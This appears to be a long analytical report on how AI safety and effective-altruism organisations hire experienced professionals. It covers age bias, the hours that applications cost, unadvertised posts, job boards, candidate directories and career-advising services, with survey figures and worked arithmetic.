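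The effective altruism leaders surveyed in 2024 also rated a second-choice senior hire far above an empty post. But they presumably had a competent second choice in mind, and hiring someone who damaged the organisation could be much worse than leaving the post empty.

Some employers do hire people from outside AI safety. Joping Chai worked at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement for a panel that included Chai, presents this as a move from outside the AI safety community.

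### Age bias

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that gergo's account left out ageism. Miller had often met young people in effective altruism who assumed older people were closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with. He also thought employers expected applicants to share left-leaning and secular views that had no logical connection to AI safety.

Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, said the charge of ageism did not match his experience. He had needed to learn the subject and how people in the field communicate, but found them receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs. He agreed that effective altruism leans left, though he thought this was less true of AI safety nonprofits than of nonprofits in other fields. He acknowledged that organisations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders.

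Neither account shows how common age bias is. Miller didn't describe a particular hiring decision. Gruban had entered the field, so he was less likely to have met the worst bias, and he had a reason to be encouraging because he worked for Successif, which helps mid-career and senior people move into AI risk. In a 2023 survey of 91 people looking for jobs in effective altruism, 11 named age as a barrier, but nearly half of the respondents were early in their careers, so some of the 11 may have felt too young.

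Research on ordinary jobs gives more reason for concern. For *Age discrimination in hiring decisions*, Carlsson and Eriksson (2019) sent Swedish employers more than 6,000 invented CVs, with applicants' ages randomly assigned from 35 to 70. The reply rate began to fall substantially for applicants in their early 40s, and it fell more steeply for women. Employers' beliefs about older workers' ambition, flexibility and ability to learn new tasks seemed to contribute. The jobs were low- or medium-skilled, so the results may not apply to hiring a chief operating officer.

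Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) analysed more than 40,000 job applications in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* and found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, especially near retirement age, but considerably less evidence of discrimination against older men. *Examining positive and negative perceptions of older workers* (2011), which combined field and laboratory studies, found a correlation of −0.30 between age and how favourably people rated candidates for selection. If the relationship is linear, age accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings (0.30²).

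Evidence is mixed on whether younger managers are more likely to discriminate against older applicants. An analysis of 15 studies found that younger workers held stronger ageist attitudes. But in Derous and Decoster's experiment with 610 human resources professionals, subtle signs of age on a CV, such as an old-fashioned name, lowered an applicant's ratings, and the effect was larger among older raters, according to the editorial *Advances in Research on Age in the Workplace and Retirement*. Dalle and co-authors tested whether traits of the decision-maker, job, organisation or sector changed the amount of age discrimination, and found no support for any of them. There is no good basis for assuming that age discrimination is either better or worse in AI safety than in other fields.

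The way employers read applications may matter more. Derous and Decoster's *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes* explains that people rely more on stereotypes when they have little information about someone, as they do with a one- or two-page CV. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each CV is in that position. Applicants in the experiment who left out their date of birth got lower ratings overall, so omitting it isn't an easy solution.

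The stereotype can also be hard to separate from the demand for context. According to gergo, managers expect older people to be harder to persuade, which he thought was probably true on average. But an average is weak evidence about a particular applicant, and a manager could present a good argument in the interview and see whether the person changes their mind.

An employer with no prejudice against older people can still screen them out indirectly. Suppose that 40% of applicants under 30 have completed a well-known fellowship, compared with 10% of those over 45. If the employer shortlists only people with the fellowship, the younger group will be four times as likely to get through. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the fellowship predicts performance in the job, so the requirement is easier to defend for a research post than for a head of finance.

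### What a hiring round costs its applicants

Linnik and Ismaili estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one vacancy, they spend 2,000 hours in total, of which 1,996 go into unsuccessful applications. Even if 90% of the applications are careless and written by AI, the other 50 people spend 200 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work.

The estimate depends on how the employer organises the round. Few employers would ask all 500 applicants to do four hours of work, so the table compares the original figures with two rounds in which most applicants leave early.

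| Hiring round | Total applicant hours |
|---|---|
| All 500 applicants spend four hours | 2,000 |
| Only 50 serious applicants spend four hours | 200 |
| All 500 spend 30 minutes, then the best 50 spend another 3.5 hours | 425 |
| The same, then five finalists spend another eight hours | 465 |

Asking for less at the start saves far more time than shortening the final tests. Moving from the first round in the table to the third saves 1,575 hours, while removing the finalists' extra eight hours would save only 40. *On failing to get EA jobs*, written from an applicant's point of view, also recommends asking for less at the start, and criticises employers who set an hours-long questionnaire or test when they plan to advance only 10% of those who complete it.

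The real totals could be higher. Five interviewees said that applications took much longer than employers had estimated, and one had found several essay questions in a form that was supposed to take half an hour. But the time isn't always wasted, because some employers pay for work tests, applicants can reuse their answers, and a strong runner-up may get a referral to another organisation. Employers spend time on applications too. Giving each of 500 applicants five minutes takes about 42 hours.

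The odds matter more to an individual applicant than the total. If a job attracts 50 equally good serious applicants, each has a 2% chance and can expect to make about 50 applications to get one job. At four hours per application, that takes 200 hours. Jim Chapman got one job from 51 applications, which suggests this estimate is plausible. Someone who works full time, looks after children and can spare four hours a week would need about 50 weeks.

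### Proposed changes to hiring

Any employer could easily adopt ordinary job titles without waiting for others to do the same. An advertisement for a "head of finance and human resources" is more likely to reach suitable people than one for an "operations generalist". Linnik and Ismaili also suggested dividing up jobs that combine unrelated duties. That's harder for an organisation of eight people, which may need one person to do the accounts, book the venue and recruit staff.

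Clear criteria would do more for people who already apply. A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism recommended in *hiring a couple of lessons* that managers work out what the job involves, list the abilities that predict success in it, and judge candidates only on those as far as possible. An organisation could still require context, but it would have to say which decisions depend on it. Hutchinson warned that a scoring system can't capture everything an employer wants and shouldn't make the decision alone. Even so, writing the criteria down first makes it harder to reject someone with 20 years of relevant experience because they seem unfamiliar.

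Better feedback could help applicants avoid repeating the same mistake. Seven interviewees saw the lack of feedback as a major problem because they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had just faced stronger competition. The email gergo sent took little effort because it gave everyone the same general reasons. Several recipients told him they appreciated it, but they couldn't learn from it which reasons applied to them. Employers could narrow this down by sending a different message after each stage, as at least one organisation has tried.

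Many candidates keep useful criticism of employers to themselves. One interviewee held back because the organisation was also a reference and had close contact with other possible employers. Linnik and Ismaili suggested that an independent group could collect comments and pass on the general findings. This might work if the group waited until it had enough replies to protect people's identities.

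Employers could also decide faster. A technology professional described companies that offer the job to the first candidate who meets all the requirements. Doing the same would shorten the eight-month rounds that people with jobs and families find hardest. But it favours early applicants, and people inside the field usually hear about vacancies sooner. An employer could avoid that by setting a closing date and promising a decision within, say, six weeks. The same interviewees suggested looking first for what a candidate would add to the team, which would help experienced applicants to organisations where nearly everyone is a young researcher.

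A more ambitious idea is for several employers to share an assessment. One interviewee recommended as a model the former Presidential Management Fellowship, which recruited people with graduate degrees in any subject into the US government. Applicants took a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and work with others. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency, and those who got a place spent two paid years there while both sides found out whether they suited each other.

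Linnik and Ismaili acknowledged that AI safety organisations can't copy the fellowship directly, because it served one employer and AI safety has many. It was also for people who had recently finished a graduate degree, so it isn't much of a precedent for recruiting 50-year-olds. Since AI safety employers disagree about the importance of context and mission alignment, they would probably accept a common test of practical skill more readily than a common judgement of commitment. If ten organisations accepted the same three-hour operations test, a candidate who applied to all ten would save 27 hours.

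Some of MATS Research's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let organisations observe four or five times as many candidates as the usual three-month fellowships. They also wanted mentors to evaluate fellows on a standard form. Four weeks would still be hard to fit around a job, and the forms would help only people who had already found a mentor in the field. A paid trial of one day a week might suit mid-career professionals better, though the employer would wait longer for the result.

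None of these changes would show whether employers are rejecting the right people. A reader of Hutchinson's post proposed letting a small random sample of rejected candidates through to the next stage. An organisation that normally sends 40 people to a work test could add five whom it had rejected for lack of context, and mark all 45 tests without knowing who had written them. Five results from one round would not prove much, but if ten organisations did this twice a year, they would have 100 such results a year and could see how often rejected candidates did as well as those they had chosen.

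## Personal networks, unadvertised posts and job boards

AI safety organisations fill many posts without advertising them. In these closed hiring rounds, they approach people they already know or ask colleagues for names. Nobody else can apply, so making hiring rounds fairer doesn't help the people who are left out. The few available estimates suggest that closed rounds are much more common for senior posts than for junior ones.

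### Why employers hire people they know

Closed hiring rounds save managers time, since reading hundreds of applications can take a week, whereas talking to six people colleagues recommend might take a day. The field is also very small, as gergo notes, so managers who need an unusual skill often think they can find most of the people who have it through their own contacts.

The damage from a bad hire grows with seniority. A weak junior researcher may waste a few months of a supervisor's time, but a weak chief operating officer can drive away good staff or break the terms of a grant before anyone notices. A colleague who has worked with a candidate can describe how they behaved when a project went wrong, which a CV can't show. Praise from a stranger at an unfamiliar company is hard to interpret.

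In Linnik and Ismaili's first study, four participants said that hiring happened most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. An employer might approach someone they knew, get a recommendation from a departing employee or meet a candidate at a conference.

William, commenting on Linnik and Ismaili's later article, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, blamed a lack of specialist recruiters. He said that staff who hire only occasionally aren't sure what a good candidate looks like, so they avoid risks and favour people they know. William had worked in regulated financial and professional services, where firms largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a post empty. The comparison is limited, because a bank can absorb a bad hire more easily than a charity with ten staff.

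Even organisations that run job boards rely on people they know. 80,000 Hours pays £750 or $1,000 to anyone who introduces a successful candidate it didn't already know about. Probably Good, a careers-advice nonprofit with its own job board, searched extensively for an executive director and then chose its head of growth. Neither case is evidence of bad hiring, since an internal candidate may already have shown that they can do much of the work, and the bonus at least rewards people for suggesting someone new.

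Each referral also influences later ones, because new employees tend to recommend people from their own circles. Suppose the field has 100 senior staff, ten of whom came from outside, and hires another 100. If 80 of the new hires come through referrals and mirror the existing staff, eight will be outsiders. If the other 20 come through advertisements and half are outsiders, that adds ten. Outsiders would make up 28 of the 200 senior staff, or 14%. If employers had advertised every post and half the new hires were still outsiders, the share would be 30%.

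The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few early outside hires can matter, since each one brings contacts the field didn't have. A commenter on gergo's post described introducing lobbyists with 20 to 40 or more years of experience to policy organisations, and recommended hiring such people for a short project first. Personal contacts can bring in very experienced people as long as somebody in the field knows them.

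### How many posts employers don't advertise

In April 2025, gergo wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles in the movement were filled outside ordinary open rounds. Besides closed rounds, his estimate includes volunteers who become employees, people who pick up a small contract after meeting someone at a conference, and people who raise money for their own projects. Outsiders can start on some of these routes without a referral.

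Conor Barnes, who works on the 80,000 Hours job board, replied to gergo that he had the same impression, but that the share of hires made without a public posting depended heavily on experience. He estimated that share at more than 80% for senior hires and roughly 20% for junior ones.

Neither estimate is based on a count. Barnes sees many vacancies, but someone who works with public advertisements hears about unadvertised posts mainly from other people. The two estimates could both be right. If the shares are 80% for senior hires and 20% for junior ones, the overall figure is 30% when a sixth of all hires are senior (0.2 + 0.6 × 1/6) and 50% when half are (0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2).

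In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), 80,000 Hours reports that employers often told its staff they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but that its job board carried fewer senior jobs than junior ones. 80,000 Hours thought employers might not often advertise senior jobs. Employers could check this by recording whether each new hire came through an advertisement, a referral or a direct approach.

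If the field filled 50 senior operations posts and 50 junior ones in a year, employers would advertise about ten of the senior posts and 40 of the junior ones, on Barnes's figures. An experienced manager who only answered advertisements, with a 2% chance each time, would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one of the ten senior posts (1 − 0.98^10). If employers advertised all 50, the chance would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

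The second figure is too hopeful for an outsider. The people who now get these posts through referrals would also apply in an open round, and an employer who prefers a familiar candidate could still choose one. The warning from gergo that relying on open rounds roughly halves a person's chances applies best to people who already have contacts, because someone without any has little chance at the unadvertised posts, however hard they look.

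The manager could also apply for the 40 junior posts, but might seem overqualified. According to *Probably Good's Quick takes* (Probably Good, 2026), employers may worry that a former manager is out of practice at hands-on work, will leave as soon as something better comes along, or will expect more money than they can offer. Probably Good recommends explaining in the application why the more junior work appeals. That could reassure an employer about the candidate's motives, but it wouldn't show recent hands-on practice.

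Rejected applicants sometimes gain contacts. A senior professional replied to gergo that an interviewer had turned them down after an hour, but had explained which skills they lacked, arranged another call to discuss where they might fit better and put them in touch with other people. The applicant called this the norm in effective altruism, but gergo thought it happened only in a minority of cases. He recommended asking for feedback before the interview ends, which people rejected on paper have no chance to do.

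### The main boards and directories

Experienced people in some industries are used to employers approaching them. Peter Drotos, who works in computer hardware, told gergo that headhunters in his field contact experienced people about a new opportunity every week. When such people hear that AI safety needs them, they ask where to apply, and the usual answer is the 80,000 Hours job board. Drotos had spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years trying to move into AI safety and was still waiting for an offer that met his own standard.

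Probably Good started its job board partly to cover problems that other boards cover less thoroughly. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Opportunities Board, and AISafety.com, which collects ways into the field, has a jobs page. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into work on major problems, runs a talent directory where candidates list themselves and employers search.

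| Service | Who chooses the entries | What users can filter by | Scale | Hires reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Its staff | Experience, skills, location | 105 AI posts a month in 2024 | About 181 new ones in its latest survey |
| Probably Good | Its staff | Cause, location, role type | Over 1,600 posts in May 2026 | No separate total for the board |
| EA Opportunities Board | CEA staff | Role type, organisation, salary | 7,900 visitors a month in July 2026 | Tracking has only just begun |
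| AISafety.com | Probably based on 80,000 Hours' listings | Posts carry experience labels | No public total | No public total |
| High Impact Professionals | Candidates list themselves | Experience, cause, location | Over 4,500 candidates in 2025 | 22 confirmed |

80,000 Hours lists only jobs that employers advertise publicly. Its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know and also take suggestions. They usually spend less than a minute on each vacancy when they know the employer and the type of job. They acknowledge that they may miss jobs at new organisations and outside the US and UK. Missing new organisations is a drawback for experienced operators, because those organisations may most need somebody to build their systems.

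The experience labels can also be misleading. 80,000 Hours uses "mid-career" for jobs that require five to nine years of experience, so jobs for someone with 15 years are under "senior". It found that jobs for people with one to nine years of experience dominated its AI listings. Leadership posts are rarer still, and those Żurek counted come to about ten a month, out of about 100 advertisements.

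80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) gives the best evidence that a job board leads to hires. Staff surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who had come through the board made up 20.8% of the top candidates. The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although the board was sending more weak applicants. These figures cover every problem area on the board, and they don't show how many of the people were senior. Some of them would have found the same vacancy elsewhere.

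Probably Good's job board grew from about 1,200 listings in January 2026 to over 1,600 in May, though only some are for AI safety jobs. Probably Good (2026), in *Launching a massively improved version of our job board*, reported well over 100,000 clicks on jobs in 12 months, but it learns about a hire only if the employer or the new employee gets in touch. FarmKind, a fundraising organisation for farmed animals, told Probably Good that it found its first employee through the board. Probably Good also says that its job board, advising and other services have together helped more than 85 people move into high-impact work since late 2024.

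The EA Opportunities Board began as a place to find internships, volunteering and part-time work, and students and young professionals ran it for a long time. It has listed full-time jobs only since April 2026. In CEA's *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, the board's manager reports that 48% of visitors weren't using other popular boards to find full-time jobs. However, the boards' listings overlap a good deal, so someone who already checks one will find fewer new jobs on another than its size suggests. Probably Good highlights about a fifth of its jobs as having a more certain impact, and the EA Opportunities Board includes most of those.

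AISafety.com uses the same experience bands as 80,000 Hours. In March 2026, its listings for people with at least ten years of experience included head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety and deputy director for responsible AI at New York's Department of Financial Services.

Linnik's search gives an idea of what an experienced generalist could find before the boards grew. Between 12 August and 17 September 2025, Linnik checked the 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and EA Opportunities boards, along with a newsletter for consultants, and found 25 AI safety jobs that matched their skills. At that rate, finding 100 would take four to five months.

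### Directories and shared lists of candidates

Unlike a job board, a directory lets employers find experienced people without advertising a post. High Impact Professionals launched its directory with about 600 candidates. Employers could search it by years of work, number of staff managed and the amount of money a person had been responsible for. An employer who needs someone to run a team of 30 can search for people who have done it, including people who have never worked in AI safety.

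So far, few people are known to have found jobs through High Impact Professionals' directory. When it had just over 4,000 profiles, the organisation knew of 22 hires, or about one for every 180 profiles. The true number is probably higher, because the organisation often learns of hires much later and assumes it never hears about some. By the end of 2025, the directory had more than 4,500 candidates and 290 organisations, but High Impact Professionals still reported only early evidence of hires and fellowships.

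The most promising part of the directory is a list of "Top Candidates". After a hiring round, an employer can invite its finalists to join the list, so other employers can see that someone in the field has already tested them. About 40 organisations had put forward more than 200 people. The list works much like a referral and could help an experienced outsider who came second, but not people who fail the first screening because they lack context.

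80,000 Hours also has a database of over 16,000 candidates, which its headhunters search for employers. In one quarter of 2026, they ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers made contact more than 2,000 times with people the headhunters had suggested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*. The person who eventually got the job had about a one in six chance of being among those suggestions.

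Part of the difficulty is that roughly half of the people who got these jobs had never been in the database, according to De Santis's 2026 post about vacancies at 80,000 Hours. Together, the two estimates imply that the headhunters suggested the eventual hire about a third of the time when that person was in the database (1/6 ÷ 1/2). Better searching and a larger database could each help. An experienced person loses little by registering, though it doesn't give them context or a reference.

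Organisations also find it hard to pass good applicants on to each other. The director of Frame, a field-building organisation that recruits communicators, wrote in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* (2026) that getting the names of another organisation's applicants took several steps, even when the applicants had agreed to share their details. The applicants then had to apply to Frame separately and answer many of the same questions again. Kairos replied that it was already piloting a shared database, Talent Commons. It has advertised for someone to lead the project, but that person would also match early-career people from Kairos's own programmes with employers, so experienced applicants may not be the main ones to benefit.

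### Whether 80,000 Hours has dropped senior posts outside AI

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-level and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists entry-level and junior jobs in those areas, mainly because people can learn skills there that they could later use in work on AI. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, William claimed that 80,000 Hours had stopped listing mid-level and senior jobs outside AI, which is partly right, and predicted that this would make AI safety's hiring problems worse.

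The board still lists jobs at every level in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism, and macrostrategy, which is research on humanity's largest long-term priorities. William's description is therefore wrong about most existential-risk work outside AI.

The board's manager thought that AI could quite plausibly transform the world within five years, and that experienced people would do much more good by working on it. The change probably affects few of the board's users. Since 80,000 Hours turned its focus to AI in 2025, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, while 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs.

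William's prediction is harder to judge. The board has not dropped any AI safety jobs, and the change might lead some experienced people from global health to consider AI, as 80,000 Hours hopes. But a hospital director who comes to the site for a senior health job may now leave before noticing that an AI safety organisation needs someone to run its operations. The board does link to other boards that list the jobs it has dropped.

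### What boards can't supply, and how much competition explains

A job board makes a post visible and can show how much experience the employer wants, but it can't supply a personal recommendation or an understanding of how the field works. Boards may also make referrals more attractive to employers, because wider advertising brings in more applications and many of the extra ones are weak. A manager who had to read hundreds of applications in one hiring round has good reason to start the next by asking friends for names.

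A simpler explanation for most rejections is that there are far fewer jobs than applicants. 10jwahl (2026), in *Is there a structural mismatch between EA-aligned talent and opportunities?*, called this "a fairly classic supply-and-demand imbalance" and wrote that jobs on the 80,000 Hours board routinely attract hundreds or thousands of applications. The post covers effective altruism in general and offers no data of its own. Still, if 300 people apply for one job, 299 will be rejected however fairly the employer chooses, and many of them may be able to do the job.

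Others in the same discussion weren't convinced that there were too few jobs. Becca Rogers thought people overlooked useful work on farmed animals in government, the media and industry because it didn't look like a recognised effective altruism career. If someone kept failing to get those jobs too, Rogers would start to wonder whether the problem was their applications, interviews or references. 10jwahl asked for examples of important jobs that were neglected and unfilled. Another reader suspected that the real constraint was often a lack of money. That is less likely to be true of AI safety now that its funding has grown so fast.

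Competition explains rejections for research jobs better than for senior operations jobs, which often attract few applicants whom employers consider suitable. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, written by organisers promoting a panel on how to enter the field, says that people get into non-research jobs mostly through referrals and familiarity with the field. When an employer rejects an experienced candidate and leaves a senior operations post empty, the candidate may have lacked knowledge of the field or a reference from someone the employer trusts.

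## Career advising and group programmes for experienced people

Several free services try to give experienced people the knowledge and contacts that a job board can't supply. Some offer a single call, while others support a person for months. Most of the yearly numbers in the table come from the Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, a list that came out of a 2025 London conference where careers advisers compared their services.

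| Service | Whom it serves | Usual format | People a year | Job moves reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successif | People with at least five years of experience, mainly for AI risk | Several sessions | 300–400 | Individual examples |
| High Impact Professionals | Mid-career and senior people, any cause | Six-week group programme | 120 in 2024, 210 projected for 2025 | 79 of 359 participants |
| Consultants for Impact | Past, present and future consultants | One or two calls, retreats | 350–400 | Over 30 by August 2024 |
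| 80,000 Hours advising | Any career stage, mostly for AI | One call | 1,317 calls in 2024 | None in its latest review |
| Probably Good | Students to mid-career, any cause | One meeting and follow-up | About 500 | Over 85 since late 2024, across all its services |

Adding up the rows would overstate how many people get help, because one person can use several services. Only Successif and High Impact Professionals limit their services to experienced people.

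### Successif

Successif began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder. Its founders believed that many mid-career and senior people shared effective altruism's values but worked on other things because they lacked information or couldn't get past some obstacle. They also thought 80,000 Hours' material mostly suited young people. Successif looked for competent people with at least five years of experience, some sympathy with the movement's aims and a basic grasp of existential risk.

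Successif at first covered six areas, from nuclear weapons to animal welfare. Of 102 early clients, who could name more than one area, 44 were interested in global health and 38 in AI safety. In late 2023, Successif reserved most of its individual advising for people moving into AI work, but kept group coaching and peer support open to everyone else. It argued that the dangers from AI might arrive soon, so the field needed people who could start work without years of study.

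A client has calls with an adviser throughout the career change. They work out which jobs might suit the client, how much to study, and when to stop studying and apply. An adviser might suggest that someone who wants to audit AI systems for catastrophic risks first take an ordinary auditing job to build skill. This slower route makes sense for a long career, but it partly conflicts with the argument that the field needs people quickly.

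Successif's early clients often feared taking a pay cut, uprooting their family, or moving to a junior post with less freedom. Some didn't know that people without a machine learning background could be useful. Advisers spent much of their time "giving people permission" to do what they already wanted. These findings come from clients, 24 of whom gave in-depth interviews. People who seek out coaching may be more likely than others to have doubts that coaching can settle, so the findings can't show how much such doubts matter compared with rejection by employers.

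By July 2025, Successif had held over 400 sessions with more than 200 professionals in three years, or about two sessions each. The figure in the advisers' list is higher, at 300 to 400 a year, but it may count sessions instead of people or reflect recent growth.

Successif describes its results through individual cases. One client talked to about 100 people before a referral led to a job. Another volunteered for four organisations, giving one a single two-hour workshop and another an hour a week for three months, and eventually joined an AI risk organisation's advisory board. None of the four had advertised for help, but the client approached each with an offer that met a particular need. Successif also warns clients that studying can become a comfortable way to put off applications and meetings. This advice is useful for people who need contacts and references more than another certificate,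 but a few chosen successes don't show how often it works.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants to Successif totalling $778,570. Its *Successif career advising 2024* (2024) announced another $1,149,000 over two years. If Successif sees 300 to 400 people a year, the later grant comes to roughly $1,400 to $1,900 per person.

### The Impact Accelerator Program

High Impact Professionals, which also runs the talent directory, offers a six-week online programme for people who aren't yet working at what it considers a high-impact organisation. Each week participants read, complete workbook exercises and meet in a small group to report on their plans. In some sessions one person describes an obstacle and the rest suggest ways around it. The group gives people a reason to do tasks they might otherwise put off after a day's work.

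The other members are mostly newcomers too, so they can't give the references that AI safety employers trust. High Impact Professionals partly makes up for this by matching participants with organisations that need skilled volunteers. In 2026 it added a track for people who want to start an organisation, with an experienced facilitator and introductions to incubators.

Volunteers lead almost all the groups, and the organisation ran on the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff in 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving then funded it for another two years, and it hired directors of programmes and marketing. It has also piloted a self-guided version with a workbook, weekly reminders and a partner to keep each participant on track. By autumn 2025 the pilot had led to 11 pledges to donate to charity but no confirmed job changes. This may mean the group sessions matter, though the pilot was new and probably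 attracted people less ready to change jobs.

The programme has published more placement figures than most services, and they change with each report. A fundraising page, *Impact Accelerator Program*, gives 38 career moves among 143 participants, or 27%. In early 2026, High Impact Professionals' *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program* reported 76 of 359. By May, its *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program* reported 79 of 359, or 22%.

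Between the first count and the last, 216 more people took part and the number of moves rose by 41, so at most 19% of the newer participants had moved. That share could still rise, because they have had less time to find work. The programme may also have become less selective as it grew, or the job market may have become harder.

It isn't clear whether the 359 include people who dropped out. The earlier 2026 announcement says that 359 people completed the programme, while the later one calls them participants. If dropouts are excluded, fewer than 22% of the people who started the programme moved.

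The destinations of these moves include MATS, GiveWell, the Malaria Consortium and companies whose founders plan to donate their profits. The 79 therefore can't all be additions to AI safety or existential-risk work, and High Impact Professionals doesn't give a breakdown in its announcements. Another 160 people were taking what it calls concrete actions, such as volunteering. The remaining 120, or a third, were in neither group.

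### Consultants for Impact

Management consultants have an advantage over most career changers because many other consultants have already made the same move. Consultants for Impact, formerly the Effective Altruism Consulting Network, connects them with each other. It offers retreats, introductions to employers, help during hiring rounds, and calls about career plans and leaving a firm. A former consultant can explain which parts of a consulting record an AI safety organisation will understand.

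According to the EA Forum topic page *Consultants for Impact*, the organisation had given individual support to over 500 consultants by August 2024 and "meaningfully helped facilitate" more than 30 career moves, a ratio of about 6%. The organisation's own Idealist profile, also titled *Consultants for Impact*, gives the number of consultants it supports as more than 1,500.

The 6% doesn't mean that its advice works less well than High Impact Professionals' programme. A person who commits to six weeks of exercises is probably close to a decision, while a consultant may book a call years before leaving their job. The two organisations may also have different standards for claiming to have helped.

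Open Philanthropy announced $1,397,395 over two years in general support for Consultants for Impact. It separately recommended $318,000 for a pilot career transition fellowship.

### Advising by 80,000 Hours

Applications for advice from 80,000 Hours rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, but its staff held 1,317 calls that year, or about one for every seven applications. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that raising its standard for accepting applicants cut calls by about 20%, and that a shortage of advisers was the main limit on growth. It also started offering calls to talented people who hadn't applied but might contribute to AI safety soon.

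The application asks which problems a person considers most pressing and which careers they are thinking about. Since 80,000 Hours turned its focus to AI in 2025, applicants who mainly want to work on something else have faced a higher bar, according to a reply by the head of advising to *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*. A senior manager who worries about AI but describes their interests in other terms could be turned down at this stage.

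An advising call usually helps people choose a direction and find others to talk to. Jim Chapman, now operations director at MATS, explored work directing philanthropic giving before looking at operations jobs at AI safety organisations. An adviser who knows the field might help someone compare options like these in an hour. But one call can't keep someone going through a year of rejections or give an employer a reason to trust them.

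At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had four advisers, who expected to hold about 300 calls in the next quarter. It was also testing a chatbot to help people prepare. In spring 2026 it advertised for up to three more advisers. In *Open position*, 80,000 Hours lists more senior people among the audiences it hoped to reach, and asks for advisers who know a subject well enough to challenge them. The job could also include designing the analysis of whether advising works and assessing the team's past small grants for career changes.

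### What the services count

The word "placement" covers several different things. In its early years, 80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes", meaning shifts of at least 20% in someone's plans that were plausibly due to its work. Someone who decided on a new career could count even if they never got a job in it. The organisation's *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 such changes by December 2013, more than 60 of them from its own survey.

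Follow-up can also favour successes. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, an adviser said that 80,000 Hours contacted people each year if it thought they had made a significant change, and followed the most important cases for several years. This shows whether a promising change lasted, but not the average result for everyone advised. It would also miss someone who followed the advice, failed to find work and lost touch.

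Satisfaction scores are easier to collect than evidence that advising helps people get jobs. People rated 80,000 Hours' calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average in 2024. Someone who had worked in management training told Successif that clients often felt coaching had improved them a lot, but that it was much harder to show they had become better managers. Similarly, a career call can be encouraging and clear without changing the person's chance of getting a job.

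Probably Good reports that its services led more than 190 people to change their career plans, and more than 380 to take about 1,100 positive actions, such as volunteering, donating or attending an event. It also reports 85 job moves, a 17-fold increase, which implies about five in the previous evaluation period. A reader of the summary asked how Probably Good separated these results from what would have happened anyway, particularly in a difficult job market.

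High Impact Professionals has one of the more careful systems for tracking results. It contacts participants one, two and six months after the programme, and then every six months. It estimates the yearly value of each new job, then discounts it for what might have happened without the move and without the programme. It counts this value for at most two and a half years, or for the length of the contract if that is shorter.

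The time limit stops a programme from claiming decades of benefit from a single job, but the estimate still depends on when the person would have moved without help. If the programme brings a move forward by six months, its real effect is half a year of work. If it took credit for the whole move, it would claim two and a half years, five times as much.

Revisions are another reason to treat a single year's figure as provisional. For 2024, High Impact Professionals first reported 36 career changes and 122 programme participants, then 43 career changes among 130 participants in a memo the next year. Some people had probably found work in the meantime, but that doesn't explain the rise in participants. The organisation later removed a few earlier career changes because they hadn't gone ahead.

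80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for its headhunting service. For 15 recent placements, it checked that the employer wasn't already considering the person and that the person hadn't applied by another route. An advising service could hardly apply the same test, because its clients usually apply for jobs themselves. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches.

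### The missing comparison group

People who apply for career advice already want to change jobs. The services then choose the applicants who seem most promising, so those they accept would probably do better than those they reject even if the advice had no effect. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar people who didn't get help.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help farmed animals, made that comparison in two randomised trials. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports on the trials, one of a one-hour advising call and the other of a nine-week online course. Staff offered each service to a random half of its applicants and turned down the rest. Six months after people applied, staff asked all of them about their career plans, attitudes and other signs of progress.

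| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered the service | 68 | 161 |
| Took it up | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth, 42 finished |
| Staff time for the whole trial | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs that both services helped. But more people in the control groups than in the treated groups failed to answer the second survey, and the control group members who did answer had already differed from the treated groups before the trials. If, for example, the most successful people in the control groups didn't reply because they had no reason to, the services would look more effective than they were. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant.

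The organisation also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn about 8 to 13 months after they applied. This avoided the problem of missing survey answers and seemed promising, but the ratings were subjective and most people wouldn't have had time to change jobs. One commenter recommended checking the profiles again later, with a rater who didn't know which group each person was in.

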